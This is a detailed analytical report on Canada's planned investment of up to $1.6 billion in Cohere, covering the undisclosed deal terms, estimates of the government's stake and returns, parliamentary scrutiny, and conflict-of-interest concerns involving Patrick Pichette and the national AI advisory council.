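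The third commitment is the most important for sovereignty, but it is narrower than Carney's summary of it. The Canadian Press paraphrased Carney as saying that Cohere would "stay Canadian" under the agreement. The commitment in the release covers only Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters. Cohere had said in April that it would also remain Canadian-owned, but the October list does not include ownership. A foreign company could buy all of Cohere's shares, keep it as a Canadian subsidiary with a head office in Toronto, and satisfy the published wording.

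Keeping a headquarters in Canada is also easier than keeping the activities that make it valuable. When Cohere announced its merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha, it described the combined company as "anchored in" both countries. That description is compatible with a Canadian head office but doesn't specify where Cohere will put its senior researchers or train its best models. The government could have asked Cohere to keep a minimum share of its research staff in Canada, as it once asked GM for a minimum share of production, but it has not announced any such requirement.

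### The Series E round

Canada is buying its shares in Cohere's Series E financing round. Cohere (2026) announced the initial close on the same day as Carney's speech and set a target of $7 billion. At an initial close, the first investors complete their agreements with the company, which can then keep raising money from others.

*'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the companies of Schwarz Group lead the round. The Canadian government, Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital are new investors, while Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before. The government is new only as a direct buyer, since BDC bought shares in 2025.

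Canada's maximum contribution is about 23 percent of the $7 billion target and nearly twice the US$600 million (roughly $840 million) that Schwarz Group committed as lead investor. The other investors' amounts are not public, so Nvidia or another investor could be contributing more than Canada. But the government was a large enough buyer to negotiate its own terms, and it would be useful to know whether CDEV did so or accepted what Schwarz Group had arranged.

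Cohere declined to disclose how much of its $7 billion target investors had committed. Its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it", Dina reported. Telecompaper's headline, *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*, wrongly presented the target as money already raised. The claim that this is the largest private financing by a Canadian technology company depends on how much Cohere ends up raising.

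In September, McLauchlan noted, the *Globe and Mail* had reported that Cohere was in talks to raise US$2 billion to US$3 billion from the Canadian government and existing backers, at a valuation of US$20 billion. By the end of October, its target had grown to up to US$5 billion at about the same valuation.

Cohere put its valuation at $35.7 billion. In September 2025, its shareholders had valued it at US$7 billion, or about $9.8 billion. The Chinese technology site 智东西 (Zhidongxi) calculated in *拟融资334亿* (2026) that the company would be worth 3.6 times as much if it reached its target. Some of that increase is the new cash, without which the valuation is US$20.5 billion, or 2.9 times the 2025 figure.

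Cohere's annual recurring revenue (its subscription and similar sales, expressed as a yearly rate) grew by more than 165 percent in the year to September 2026, so the price investors paid for each dollar of revenue rose by at most about a tenth. The government therefore does not appear to have bought at a valuation that had grown much faster than sales. This doesn't show that $35.7 billion is a good price, since the 2025 price may have been too high and both figures come from the company.

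### Whether Ottawa has paid anything

Some journalists wrote as if the purchase was complete. According to the headline on Trinh's article, taxpayers "now" owned part of Cohere, and Scott wrote that the federal government had "cut the cheque" for what was probably its largest share purchase in a single private technology company. Neither article gave the date or amount of a payment.

The government's release described the investment in the future tense and mentioned no payment. 财联社 (Cailian Press) reported in Chinese, in *英伟达站台参投* (2026), that Cohere had obtained funding commitments from Canada, Nvidia and other investors. Telecompaper listed Canada among the participants in the initial close. Investors often pay and receive shares at a close, so Ottawa may have paid a first instalment by then, but it could equally have signed a contract that requires its first payment later. The public statements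 establish a commitment of up to $1.6 billion but don't show that any federal money has reached Cohere.

The words "up to" add to the uncertainty. They could mean that the government will pay the whole amount unless Cohere misses a condition, or that it can choose at each stage whether to continue. The government would carry less risk under the second arrangement, because it could choose to stop paying if Cohere struggled.

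### What the public can and cannot see

CDEV declined to disclose the terms when asked, so the table marks terms missing from the 29 October announcements as withheld. The government may not have every right marked this way. For example, Canada may have no seat on Cohere's board, just as the US government has none on Intel's, but readers can't tell from the announcements.

| Item | Status | What the announcements revealed |
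|---|---|---|
| Maximum investment | Published | Up to $1.6 billion, in stages |
| Percentage owned | Withheld | No official figure, though outsiders can estimate it |
| Share class | Withheld | "Equity", with no indication of ordinary or preferred shares |
| Price | Partly published | The valuation of the round, but not the government's price per share |
| Board seat or observer (someone who attends meetings without a vote) | Withheld | Nothing |
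| Vetoes | Withheld | Nothing |
| Milestones | Partly published | Payment in stages, but not their number, size, dates or conditions |
| Penalties for missed commitments | Withheld | A general promise to hold Cohere accountable |
| Rights on a sale or relocation | Partly published | A commitment to keep the incorporation and headquarters in Canada, but no remedy if Cohere breaks it and nothing about a sale |
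| Exit | Withheld | Nothing on when or to whom the government can sell its shares |
| Progress reports | Partly published | "Regular" reporting, but not who receives the reports, how often, or whether the public can read them |

The published items mostly concern what Cohere will do for Canada, while most of the withheld items concern what Canada can do if the deal goes badly. By contrast, the GM shareholders' agreement was public, but the details of the production commitment were harder to find.

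### How much of Cohere $1.6 billion buys

Outsiders can estimate Canada's percentage from Cohere's valuation, as long as they know whether $35.7 billion includes the new money. Dina reported Bloomberg's figure of US$20.5 billion without it, and Cailian Press attributed the same distinction to Chadwick. The reports also equate $7 billion with US$5 billion, an exchange rate of 1.4 Canadian dollars to the US dollar. At that rate, US$20.5 billion is $28.7 billion, and adding the target for the round gives exactly the figure that Cohere announced:

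$28.7 billion + $7 billion = $35.7 billion.

So $35.7 billion is the post-money valuation. If the government pays the full $1.6 billion at the same price as everyone else, its share is:

$1.6 billion ÷ $35.7 billion = 4.5 percent.

The estimated stake depends on whether $35.7 billion is the pre-money or post-money valuation. If it were pre-money, the post-money valuation would be $7 billion higher and the stake would be about 3.7 percent ($1.6 billion ÷ $42.7 billion), but the evidence is strongly against this reading.

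The stake could differ from 4.5 percent. If Cohere raised only half of its $7 billion target, it would issue fewer new shares and the government would own about 5 percent. If the valuation leaves out the shares due to Aleph Alpha's owners, and they get the 10 percent of the combined company reported in April, Canada's share would fall to about 4 percent. Future funding rounds would also dilute the stake.

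Paying in stages further complicates the estimate. Suppose the government pays $800 million now and $800 million when Cohere is worth twice as much. If Canada buys all the shares at today's price, it gets 4.5 percent before any dilution. If it pays the new price for the second instalment, that instalment buys about half as many shares, and the total is around 3.4 percent. The fixed price is better for taxpayers if Cohere's value rises, but worse if the value falls and the government still has to buy.

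Cohere published its valuation on the day of the announcement, so protecting that figure is no longer a good reason to keep the government's percentage stake secret. The official percentage could still show whether the government paid a different price from other investors or had received only part of its shares so far. Taxpayers have an obvious interest in both.

### What a sale for $10 billion would return

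How much the government would receive from a sale of Cohere depends on which class of shares it holds. If the government had paid all $1.6 billion, the Series E round had reached $7 billion, and a buyer later paid $10 billion for a debt-free Cohere, the result would be bad for the Series E investors, who would have bought at a valuation of $35.7 billion.

The table shows what the government would receive under four possible arrangements. A one-times liquidation preference equals the amount invested. For simplicity, the figures exclude any preferences held by investors from earlier rounds.

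| Arrangement | Government receives |
|---|---|
| Everyone holds ordinary shares | About $0.45 billion |
| The government holds ordinary shares, while the other Series E investors have a one-times preference | About $0.24 billion |
| All Series E investors, including the government, have a one-times preference of equal rank | $1.6 billion |
| As above, but they also share in what is left | About $1.73 billion |

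In the first case, the government gets 4.5 percent of $10 billion. In the second, the other Series E investors take back their $5.4 billion, and the government gets about 5.3 percent of the remaining $4.6 billion, which is its share of the remaining stock. In the third, the $10 billion is enough to repay the whole round, so the government recovers all of its money. In the fourth, it recovers its money and also gets 4.5 percent of the remaining $3 billion.

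Older investors' claims might not change the third result. Cohere had raised about US$1.6 billion (roughly $2.2 billion) by April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026). Even if all of it carried a one-times preference, the total claims would be about $9.2 billion, just under the sale price. But the shares issued for Aleph Alpha could also carry preferences, which might push the total above $10 billion.

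The order of repayment would then decide who lost money, as it would at a lower price. In a sale for $5 billion, the Series E investors could not all recover their $7 billion. If they ranked equally, and ahead of everyone else, the government would get about $1.14 billion. If the government ranked behind the other Series E investors, it would get nothing, because those investors' claims exceed $5 billion.

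Investors in a private company's late rounds usually get preferred shares, so the third arrangement is more plausible than the first two, though still a guess. A liquidation preference would normally protect only the money the government had paid by the time of the sale. It might not help if Cohere went public at a low price, because preferred shares commonly convert into ordinary ones when a company lists on a stock exchange.

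The preference matters mainly if Cohere turns out to be worth less than its valuation. If the company sold for $50 billion, the government would receive about $2.2 billion, a profit of around $600 million, whether it held ordinary shares or converted from preferred ones, assuming no later round had diluted its stake. Either kind of share fits Carney's promise that Canadians would benefit from the company's success.

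### Which unknowns matter most

The exact size of the government's stake in Cohere is the best-known omission from the announcement, and probably the least important. Outsiders can already estimate it to within about a percentage point, if the government pays in full and at the same price as the other investors. A stake of 4 or 5 percent is too small to control the company unless the shares carry extra votes, so the terms of the contract matter more than the exact percentage.

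The share class and its rank in repayment matter most for taxpayers' money. In the $10 billion example, they are worth over a billion dollars. The conditions for each stage matter almost as much, because they determine whether Ottawa can limit its losses by stopping payment.

The most important unknown in the deal is what the government can do if Cohere breaks a commitment. Staged payments give the government some power, but only until it makes the last one. The jobs and computing targets run to 2030, so if the last payment is made in 2028, the government will need another remedy for the remaining years, such as a penalty or a right to sell its shares back to Cohere. Withholding money could also weaken a company that the government partly owns.

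Scott found in early November that venture capitalists had similar questions. They read investment contracts for a living, but could not tell from the announcement which milestones Cohere had to reach or what control the government had obtained.

A veto over a sale would matter a great deal because the published commitments don't rule out a foreign owner. Even without a veto, ministers can review foreign takeovers and block some of them under the Investment Canada Act, as they could before the government bought any Cohere shares. But the act would not necessarily stop Cohere from gradually moving its research abroad under its existing owners. To stop that, the government would need a contractual right, and someone would have to notice the move. The progress reports are the obvious place to look for signs of it, if the public is allowed to read them.

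## The Conservative challenge and the first replies, early November

Conservative MPs began asking about the Cohere deal within days of Carney's speech in Montréal. On 2 November, McIntyre reported questions from two of them, Adam Chambers and Leslyn Lewis, and the first refusal to answer. Neither MP asked the government to cancel the purchase in the remarks she reported.

### What Chambers and Lewis asked

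Chambers, who represents the Ontario riding of Simcoe North, called the investment good news for Cohere and welcomed the company's growth. But he didn't see why the government "has to be on the cap table of Cohere" for the company to succeed. (A cap table lists a company's shareholders and what each owns.) He argued that if the deal had strong terms for investors, it should have attracted enough private money. He said Canada has large pension plans and plenty of investors interested in technology, and asked, "so what's the gap the government was trying to fill in this case?" Chambers said he would not judge whether taxpayers had got a good deal until the government provided more information.

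Lewis is Solomon's Conservative counterpart, the party's critic for AI and digital government. In a statement on X, she asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what say they would have in its direction, and what guarantees they had that its technology and operations would stay in Canada. She also asked what would happen if someone bought the company or if it failed to meet its commitments. She wrote that her party would press for "clear terms, measurable benefits and accountability for every taxpayer dollar".

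Lewis's question about technology goes beyond Cohere's five published commitments, none of which requires the company to keep its technology in Canada. Much of a language model's value lies in its weights, the numbers set during training. A company can copy the weights to another country in hours, or transfer the legal rights to a foreign subsidiary, without moving its head office. This is a practical concern because, after the merger with Aleph Alpha, the combined company will have researchers in both Canada and Germany.

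The two MPs would probably want different contracts. If the government has no good reason to be a shareholder, as Chambers suspects, it should presumably interfere as little as possible once it becomes one. The American deal with Intel would then be a reasonable model, because the U.S. government has no board seat and promises to vote with the board. Lewis seems to want Canadians to have more say than that. An opposition party doesn't have to settle such differences, but ministers can expect complaints about meddling if the contract gives them a lot of influence and about weakness if it gives them little. They therefore have a political reason to keep quiet as well as a commercial one.

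### Justifying the purchase and publishing its terms

The Conservatives wanted the government to justify buying the shares and, separately, to publish the terms it had agreed to.

Ministers could meet part of the demand for a justification without disclosing contract terms such as the share price or any veto rights. To answer Chambers, for example, they could say whether private investors had offered to buy the shares that Canada is buying, and what Cohere would have done without federal money.

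The rest of the justification depends on the terms. In its October release, the Prime Minister of Canada's office gave two main reasons why the public would benefit: Canadians would share in Cohere's success, and paying in stages would "hold the company accountable to deliver benefits". The benefit to Canadians therefore depends on the price and class of their shares and on what the government can do when Cohere misses a target. These details are in a confidential document, so the government has asked the public to accept the justification without being able to check it.

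People who support the purchase also need to know the terms. A nationalist who welcomes the deal because they expect it to keep Cohere Canadian has, if anything, more reason than Chambers to find out whether the government can block a foreign takeover. If it can't, Cohere may not stay Canadian.

### Was there a gap to fill?

Chambers's argument is strongest if the supposed gap was a shortage of money. Trinh cited figures from the data company CB Insights showing that Cohere had more than 60 investors, including corporations, venture capital firms and pension funds. Cohere was also spending on more than it needed to survive. BNN Bloomberg reported two weeks before the announcement that it would buy the cybersecurity company Aisle, and by then Ottawa's convention centre bore Cohere's name.

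The growth of the financing round supports the same conclusion. In September, Cohere was reportedly seeking at most US$3 billion, including federal money. In October, it would have been seeking almost US$3.9 billion even without Canada's maximum contribution of about US$1.1 billion.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The October figure is only a target. The federal money may also have attracted some of the private money, since investors are more comfortable backing a company when a government has shown it wants the company to survive. If so, subtracting Canada's contribution from the total understates what Cohere would have lost without it.

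The government and Cohere described the investment's effect slightly differently. The government's release said it will "enable" Cohere to scale and that the company will "now be able to" develop far more advanced models. In the same release, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said it "helps accelerate" what the company was already trying to do. Economists call the difference public money makes, compared with what would have happened anyway, its additionality. Gomez's wording implies that the difference here is time saved. That is a more modest claim than the government's, though saving time could still be valuable in an industry that moves as fast as AI.

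Chambers's argument is weaker if the government was paying for something that private investors don't want. Suppose a purely financial investor would have valued Canada's shares, with all their rights, at $1.5 billion, and so would have refused to pay $1.6 billion. The government could still reasonably pay that price if it thought the promises attached to the deal were worth more than $100 million to the country. In that case, private buyers would be scarce at $1.6 billion only because they don't benefit from Canadian jobs or a Canadian head office.

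The same example shows why Chambers was right to withhold judgment. If a financial investor would have valued the shares at only $1 billion, the promises would have cost $600 million. That is $600,000 a job if the whole cost is assigned to the 1,000 jobs, compared with $100,000 in the first case. Because the headline figure is $1.6 billion in both cases, an outsider would need the withheld terms to tell them apart.

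Ministers have made this defence harder to use by calling the purchase a commercial investment. If Canada paid a fully commercial price, it paid nothing extra for Cohere's promises. Cohere may have agreed because the promises cost it little, or because it couldn't find enough other investors at that price. It may also have wanted the government as a shareholder to reassure other governments considering its software. Intel had warned its investors that having a government as a shareholder could hurt foreign sales. Cohere earned most of its revenue outside Canada in 2025, so it had reason to consider both possibilities.

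Solomon has explained the gap differently. In his interview with Soltys, published later in November, he presented equity stakes as part of a strategy to keep Canada's AI champions from leaving. He had made a similar point in the October release, when he said founders should not have to leave Canada to build a company that succeeds around the world. On this account, Cohere's ability to raise money elsewhere is the problem, because foreign investors might want the company to move closer to them.

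This answers Chambers better than a shortage of capital does, and it also explains why the pension plans he cites might not be a substitute. Pension funds could supply Canadian money, but they invest to pay their members' pensions and would have no mandate to accept a lower return to keep a head office in Toronto.

However, Cohere had already said in April, six months before the federal investment, that its headquarters would stay in Canada. The government may have gained a way to enforce that promise, which Cohere could previously have dropped at any time. That would be worth paying for, but the promise is enforceable only if the contract contains a remedy, which is what Lewis had asked about.

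### CDEV's refusal and Champagne's defence

CDEV declined to disclose the terms to McIntyre. The corporation and its subsidiaries had revealed more about their GM and Air Canada shares, but securities law would have made much of that public anyway. CDEV had more discretion over what to disclose about Cohere.

CDEV could not have answered everything the Conservatives asked. It carries out transactions for the government and can explain what rights it negotiated, but ministers decide whether to put public money into an AI company, so Chambers's question about the gap was for them. The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, could respond to both demands because CDEV reports to Parliament through him.

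Champagne spoke about Cohere that evening at the Canadian Club of Ottawa, a few hours after The Logic published McIntyre's article. He was promoting the federal budget, due three days later, in an on-stage conversation with Brian Platt of Bloomberg. Riehl (2026), in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment*, reported that Platt asked whether the government was looking to take more stakes in companies. Champagne replied that Cohere was "a poster child of what you want to do".

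He argued that other countries had supported their own AI champions and that Canada had taken stakes in strategic industries before. He added that "scale matters" in some of these industries, and that the government needs to help companies become large enough to compete globally. Champagne described stakes in general-purpose technology companies, whose products are useful across the whole economy, as "strategic" and expected the state to become more involved.

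The expense of training large models could be part of an answer to Chambers, since a company that raises too little may fall behind and never recover. But this shows only that Cohere needed a lot of money. Champagne would also have had to show that private investors would have provided too little, or would have demanded something harmful to Canada in return.

His appeal to precedent is weaker than it sounds. In the best-known Canadian example, the GM rescue, the financing gap was obvious because the company was heading for bankruptcy and private lenders had stopped lending. The government also announced the size of its GM stake and its right to name a director. If that rescue is a precedent for buying shares in Cohere, it is arguably also a precedent for disclosing the details of the stake.

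It was also early to call Cohere a poster child, since the government had announced the investment only four days before and the main targets run to 2030. Champagne may have meant only that Cohere is the right kind of company to support, which people can judge now. He said the least about whether the government had supported it in the right way. He was answering a question about future investments, so one can't fault him for dodging Lewis's list on that occasion, but he was the minister responsible for the corporation that had refused to answer it.

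Champagne had faced a similar dispute as industry minister in 2023, when MPs could see the Volkswagen battery contract only under supervision and without taking notes.

Solomon had also told BetaKit that the stake would not be a one-off, and the government has two funds that can buy shares in other companies. The prospect of more investments makes the Cohere terms more important to both sides. The next company to negotiate with Ottawa could use those terms as a starting point, which CDEV can reasonably want to avoid. But if the Cohere deal is the model for a new policy, Parliament has a stronger interest in seeing the terms before the government repeats them.

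### Venture investors, Balsillie and the deal's supporters

Outside Parliament, where opinion did not divide neatly by party, Scott found technology leaders and nationalists celebrating the purchase as a win for Cohere and for Canada's ambition to have its own technology. Policy specialists questioned whether the government should invest so much in one company, or pick winners at all. The venture capitalists he spoke to mostly wanted to know about the milestones and the government's means of control.

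These investors know better than almost anyone which clauses matter, but they also have their own interests. Scott calculated that the Cohere commitment was nearly as large as the sum the government had recently promised to all of Canadian venture capital. Fund managers who must share that sum may well be critical of one company receiving almost as much. They also routinely keep the terms of their own deals private. Their curiosity is good evidence that the announcement left out important information, but not that investors in private companies normally publish it. The argument for publication has to be that this investor is spending public money.

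Jim Balsillie made a more pointed objection. He was co-chief executive of Research in Motion, the Canadian company that made the BlackBerry phone, and has long argued for a more active national technology policy. According to Riehl's summary of a column by John Ivison in the *National Post*, Balsillie told Ivison that the Cohere deal undermines the imperative for strategic government investments. Unlike Chambers, who doubts that the government needed to invest, Balsillie apparently thinks that it should make strategic investments and that this one weakens the case for them.

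If that reading is right, Balsillie is a more awkward critic for the government than someone who opposes public shareholdings on principle. Ministers can answer an opponent of that kind by pointing to other countries that support their AI companies. To answer a critic who supports the idea but thinks Canada has done it badly, they would have to defend the details of this purchase, most of which they have not released.

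Gomez said at the announcement, "We now have the largest AI company outside the United States and China." He called the investment a vote of confidence in Canada's ability to build world-leading technology. Cohere told Trinh that its customers had increased twentyfold in a year, to 300, and included Fujitsu, the bank RBC, the German submarine maker TKMS and Aston Martin's Formula One team.

A twentyfold increase to 300 customers implies that Cohere had about 15 a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, its recurring revenue rose by a little more than 165 percent, to about 2.7 times its previous level. If both figures are right, the average customer now pays around an eighth of what the average customer paid before. Most of the new customers may be small, or Cohere may have changed what it counts, for example by including Aleph Alpha's clients. Revenue growth is the better guide to the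 company's progress, and it is still impressive.

Supporters and critics often seemed to be discussing different things. Supporters celebrated Cohere, its growth and its nationality, but few of the objections were about the company. Chambers was pleased for Cohere, and the venture investors would have asked the same questions about any other company. Even if everything Gomez said was right, it did not show whether the government had made a good investment, because a successful company can be a poor purchase if the price is too high or the buyer's rights are weak.

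### Cohere in the House of Commons

Conservatives had questioned Solomon about Cohere before the share purchase. In a committee exchange published on openparliament.ca, Michael Cooper, an Alberta MP, asked him to say yes or no to whether the government had been aware that the earlier $240 million for computing would go "straight into the pockets of a U.S.-based company". CoreWeave, which was building the data centre, is American, but Cooper's phrase was unfair because Cohere was to receive computing in return.

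Solomon answered twice that the government was very proud to have invested in Cohere. He added that only the United States, China, France and Canada had companies that make large language models. This was an exaggeration, since companies in South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates also build them. More importantly, Cooper had asked what the government knew about where its money would go, and Solomon replied by praising Cohere. Champagne similarly said in November that Canadians should be proud of the investment.

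Lewis had promised that her party would press for the terms, but the Conservatives did not always give them priority in Question Period, the daily session in which MPs question ministers. On 3 November, the day after McIntyre's article appeared, the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre opened with questions about trade talks with the United States and the cost of food, according to *QP*, a press-gallery journalist's account of the session (Smith, 2026). He also raised corporate influence, but in connection with company-paid employees working in the government's Major Projects Office. On 19 November the party led with the deficit and housing, according to Smith's *QP* for that day.

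These opening questions cover only two days, so they are a poor guide to everything the Conservatives asked in November. Party leaders tend to choose subjects that already affect voters' budgets, unlike the share class of an investment in a software company. Detailed questions about a contract are better suited to a committee, where an MP can follow up an evasive answer. Cohere did come up in committee in November, when MPs questioned its former director Patrick Pichette about his ties to the company, as McIntyre reported in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (2026).

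### Why the deficit would not show the cost

The Cohere purchase was unlikely to add to the deficit that the Conservatives were attacking. Unlike a grant, which is spent and adds to the deficit, a share purchase exchanges cash for an asset the government can later sell. Federal accounts normally treat this as a non-budgetary transaction. The government may have to borrow the money, but the deficit doesn't rise as long as the shares are worth what it paid.

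Champagne told the Commons on 19 November that the deficit was down and that the government was balancing its operating budget early. Both claims could have been true whatever he had agreed to pay for Cohere. The accounting treatment is sensible, since a shareholding is an asset. It also makes buying shares politically easier than giving grants, because a minister can commit $1.6 billion without finding equal savings or explaining a larger deficit.

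The cost appears in the deficit if the shares turn out to be worth less than the government paid, as happened with GM. If officials judged that Canada's shares in Cohere were worth 10 percent less than their price, perhaps because they carried weaker rights than other investors' shares, the expense on the full purchase would be $160 million. If the government published that figure separately, it would be a rough official estimate of what Canada had paid for Cohere's promises. But when the government wrote off the Chrysler loan in 2018, it did not name the borrower.

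## Conflict-of-interest questions, October and November

Lucy Hargreaves, quoted by Soltys, objected to the Cohere deal on the grounds that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same companies". Someone with several interests in a company may let one influence a decision that should depend on another, so her objection would stand even if CDEV had negotiated an excellent price.

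Secrecy makes a conflict of interest harder to detect. Suppose a department buys Cohere's software for 50,000 civil servants. It may have chosen the best product, or it may be trying to support a company whose shares the government owns. To judge which is more likely, an outsider would want to know what the government stood to gain as a shareholder, but CDEV has declined to disclose most of that.

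Hargreaves's group, Build Canada, does not automatically oppose the government. In a hostile opinion piece, *Carney Selling Canada Publicly Owned Tech Gem*, Holcroft (2026) argued that Carney's policies already follow the group's memos remarkably closely and that the group's agenda would enrich its own members.

### Six pairs of roles

The four roles make six pairs, and each could distort a different decision.

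| Roles | Decision at risk | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and customer | Awarding a software contract | Officials favour Cohere because its sales raise the value of the government's shares |
| Owner and regulator | Writing a privacy or safety rule, or reviewing a foreign takeover | Ministers weaken a rule that would hurt Cohere, or approve a sale because the price is high |
| Owner and funder | Offering another grant or joining the next financing round | The government keeps paying to protect its earlier investment |
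| Funder and customer | Renewing a contract | A department keeps a poor product because Cohere needs the revenue to meet its commitments |
| Funder and regulator | Investigating or fining the company | Officials hold back because a fine would use up money meant for jobs and computing |
| Customer and regulator | Judging whether a product is safe | A finding against Cohere would force departments to replace their own software |

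The government's role as a customer is the least established. A spokesperson for Solomon said the non-binding memorandum of August 2025 would include discussions about "potential future testing or evaluation" of Cohere's tools, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools as it seeks to adopt more*. But under the June 2026 strategy, the government plans to become an anchor customer for Canadian AI firms. The Deep Dive's *Canada To Fund AI Firms And Take Equity Stakes* warned that rivals may doubt the neutrality of federal buying if Ottawa owns shares in some of the bidders.

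A rough calculation shows why they might. If Cohere's annual sales were US$240 million before their latest year of growth, Series E investors paid roughly 30 times sales. At that multiple, a new federal contract worth $10 million a year would add $300 million to Cohere's valuation. A 4.5 percent stake would gain $13.5 million, more than the contract costs in a year. Valuations don't move this mechanically, and the officials choosing the software would not receive the gain. The political motive is probably stronger. Champagne has called Cohere a poster child for government investment, so it would be embarrassing if federal departments then chose a competitor.

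Some of the regulation is still being planned. Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026) reported that the June plan combined equity stakes with safeguards against AI's risks. Solomon has also discussed planned data privacy legislation, including rules on deepfakes, according to BetaKit's *The feds are picking Canadian tech winners through MOUs*. Solomon, who defends the Cohere stake in public, is therefore also preparing rules that could affect the company's costs.

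A foreign takeover would create the sharpest conflict between the government's roles as owner and regulator. If an American company offered $70 billion for Cohere, the government would stand to roughly double its money as a shareholder, assuming it had paid in full and no later round had diluted its stake. But as the regulator of foreign investment, the government might have good reasons to block the sale.

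Governments have managed such combinations before. Ottawa regulated car safety while it owned GM shares. It also helps that different bodies handle the roles at Cohere. CDEV negotiated the share purchase, while another minister, Joël Lightbound, is responsible for procurement. This separation has limits, since the ministers sit in the same cabinet and the government's announcement of the 2025 memorandum named both Solomon and Lightbound. With GM, the public could also read the shareholders' agreement and see what powers the government had as an owner.

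### Patrick Pichette before the committee

MPs have looked most closely at Patrick Pichette, the former Google finance chief who runs Digital Transformation Canada. The government launched the agency on 3 September 2026, after investment talks with Cohere had begun. It manages federal technology and technology purchases, and its tasks include buying more from Canadian firms and giving departments a shared set of AI tools, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*.

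Pichette had led Inovia's investment in Cohere and was on Cohere's board in November 2025, when he made a submission to the government's AI strategy task force. McIntyre reported that Pichette had urged Ottawa to declare Cohere a national champion. The advice served the interests of Cohere, to which he owed a duty as a director, but it may have had little effect because Joly had already promised that September to make the company a "Canadian champion".

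Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed Pichette's appointment to run the agency and called him "the perfect person to lead it", as Scott reported in *Feds appoint Patrick Pichette CEO of new digital transformation agency* (2026). Pichette had recently been a director of Cohere, a supplier whose products the agency might buy, though Gomez may well have been right about his qualifications.

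On 19 November Pichette appeared before the House of Commons government operations committee. Conservative MPs questioned whether he stood to benefit from federal support for Cohere, and one, Dan Mazier, asked about the 2025 submission. CP24's *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026) also reported that MPs grilled him about Cohere and Inovia, but did not name their parties.

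Pichette told the committee that he had left Cohere's board when he took the government job, had "cut all ties" with the company and had not been in contact with it since. He acknowledged that he knew during the summer, before his appointment, that Cohere and the government were discussing an investment. He said he was not involved in Inovia's latest investment in Cohere, and that the agency's new chief operating officer would handle decisions involving the company.

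He also said that he was working for $1 a year and would give a government stipend to charity. His salary has little bearing on the conflict, which concerns the investments he made before he joined the government.

No source establishes that Pichette acted improperly, or that he took part in the government's decision to buy the shares.

### Whether he still has a financial interest

Pichette probably still had an indirect financial interest in Cohere on the day he testified. He described himself as a "passive shareholder" after resigning from Inovia, and Inovia had confirmed in September that any remaining interest he held in its funds would go into a blind trust. Inovia was among the investors named in Cohere's October financing round. How much he would gain from Cohere's success depends on which funds he has an interest in and how much of each he owns, and neither is public. His statement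 that he had cut all ties suggests, but doesn't prove, that he owns no Cohere shares in his own name.

Pichette told MPs he had no idea whether Inovia was still invested in Cohere. He may have meant that he no longer sees the firm's holdings. But the list of investors in the October round was public, so he could have found out without inside access.

About 11 weeks after his appointment, Pichette said the blind trust would be in place "in the coming weeks". The federal Conflict of Interest Act generally gives full-time cabinet appointees 120 days to sell assets that government decisions could affect, or to put them in a blind trust. If that period began on 3 September, his deadline is around New Year. He said he was working with the ethics commissioner, who administers the act.

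In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what happens to them. This works well for listed shares, which the trustee can sell the next day. Interests in venture capital funds are much harder to sell, and Pichette knows what he is putting into the trust. Unless he has reason to think the trustee has found a buyer, he can reasonably assume he still gains when Inovia's companies do well.

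His recusal from decisions about Cohere is therefore the more important safeguard. The act requires officials to withdraw from matters in which they have a conflict. The commissioner can also set up a conflict-of-interest screen and publish its terms. Under a screen, a named person keeps such matters away from the official. Carney has one for companies connected to his former employer, Brookfield. A published screen would be stronger than a promise to a committee because outsiders could see what it covered.

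The scope matters because many of the agency's decisions could affect Cohere without mentioning it. If Pichette decided that departments should run AI models on government-owned machines, Cohere would benefit because it specialises in selling such systems. Choosing a rival's chatbot would hurt it. But if he withdrew from every such decision, he could hardly do his job, part of which is to speed up the use of AI across the public service. Giving the Cohere decisions to the chief operating officer also leaves them with someone inside the agency Pichette runs, who is less independent than an outside official would be.

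### The advisory council

On 2 October Carney named Pichette and 12 others to a new National Council on Artificial Intelligence. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the council will advise on "fostering national champions", building sovereign infrastructure and making AI safer. These subjects cover both the government's support for companies like Cohere and the rules they must follow. BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory* (2026) reported that Carney planned to take an active part in setting the agenda.

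Another member, Jordan Jacobs, is managing partner of Radical Ventures, an early investor in Cohere. The firm was raising a US$4 billion fund for later-stage companies, according to *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (Hemmadi, 2026). If Radical still owns Cohere shares, Jacobs has an interest in federal support for the company. He could also have an interest in which companies the government champions next, because federal money could raise the value of other companies in Radical's funds.

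The evidence on John Graham is much weaker. He heads CPP Investments, which manages the Canada Pension Plan's money, and no source establishes that he or the fund has a stake in Cohere. The Public Sector Pension Investment Board, which does own Cohere shares, is a separate organisation, though the two are easily confused. Large pension funds also invest in startups through venture capital firms, so a list of CPP Investments' direct holdings would not rule out an indirect stake.

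According to the department's page, the council will provide "independent, practical advice", but the page gives no rules on when members must declare an interest or withdraw. Members may still have to follow such rules. The Conflict of Interest Act covers people whom cabinet formally appoints, including many part-time appointees, but not everyone who advises a prime minister. Pichette's duties under the act come with his full-time job, so they should also apply in the council's meetings. It is unclear which rules bind Jacobs and Graham.

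There is no evidence that the council influenced the Cohere purchase. Carney created it less than four weeks before the announcement, when talks with the company were already under way. Its future advice is a more realistic concern. Excluding every investor would deprive the government of people who know how AI companies raise money, and Canada has few such people. With a public register of members' interests, the government could keep their expertise and readers could discount their advice where necessary. Mazier could question Pichette about his 2025 recommendation because the submission was public.

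### Which terms would help

Disclosing the milestones for the staged payments would probably help outsiders most. If one milestone is a sales target, a federal software contract could help Cohere reach it and so release more federal money. This would be less worrying if the target excluded sales to the government or an independent party decided whether Cohere had met it.

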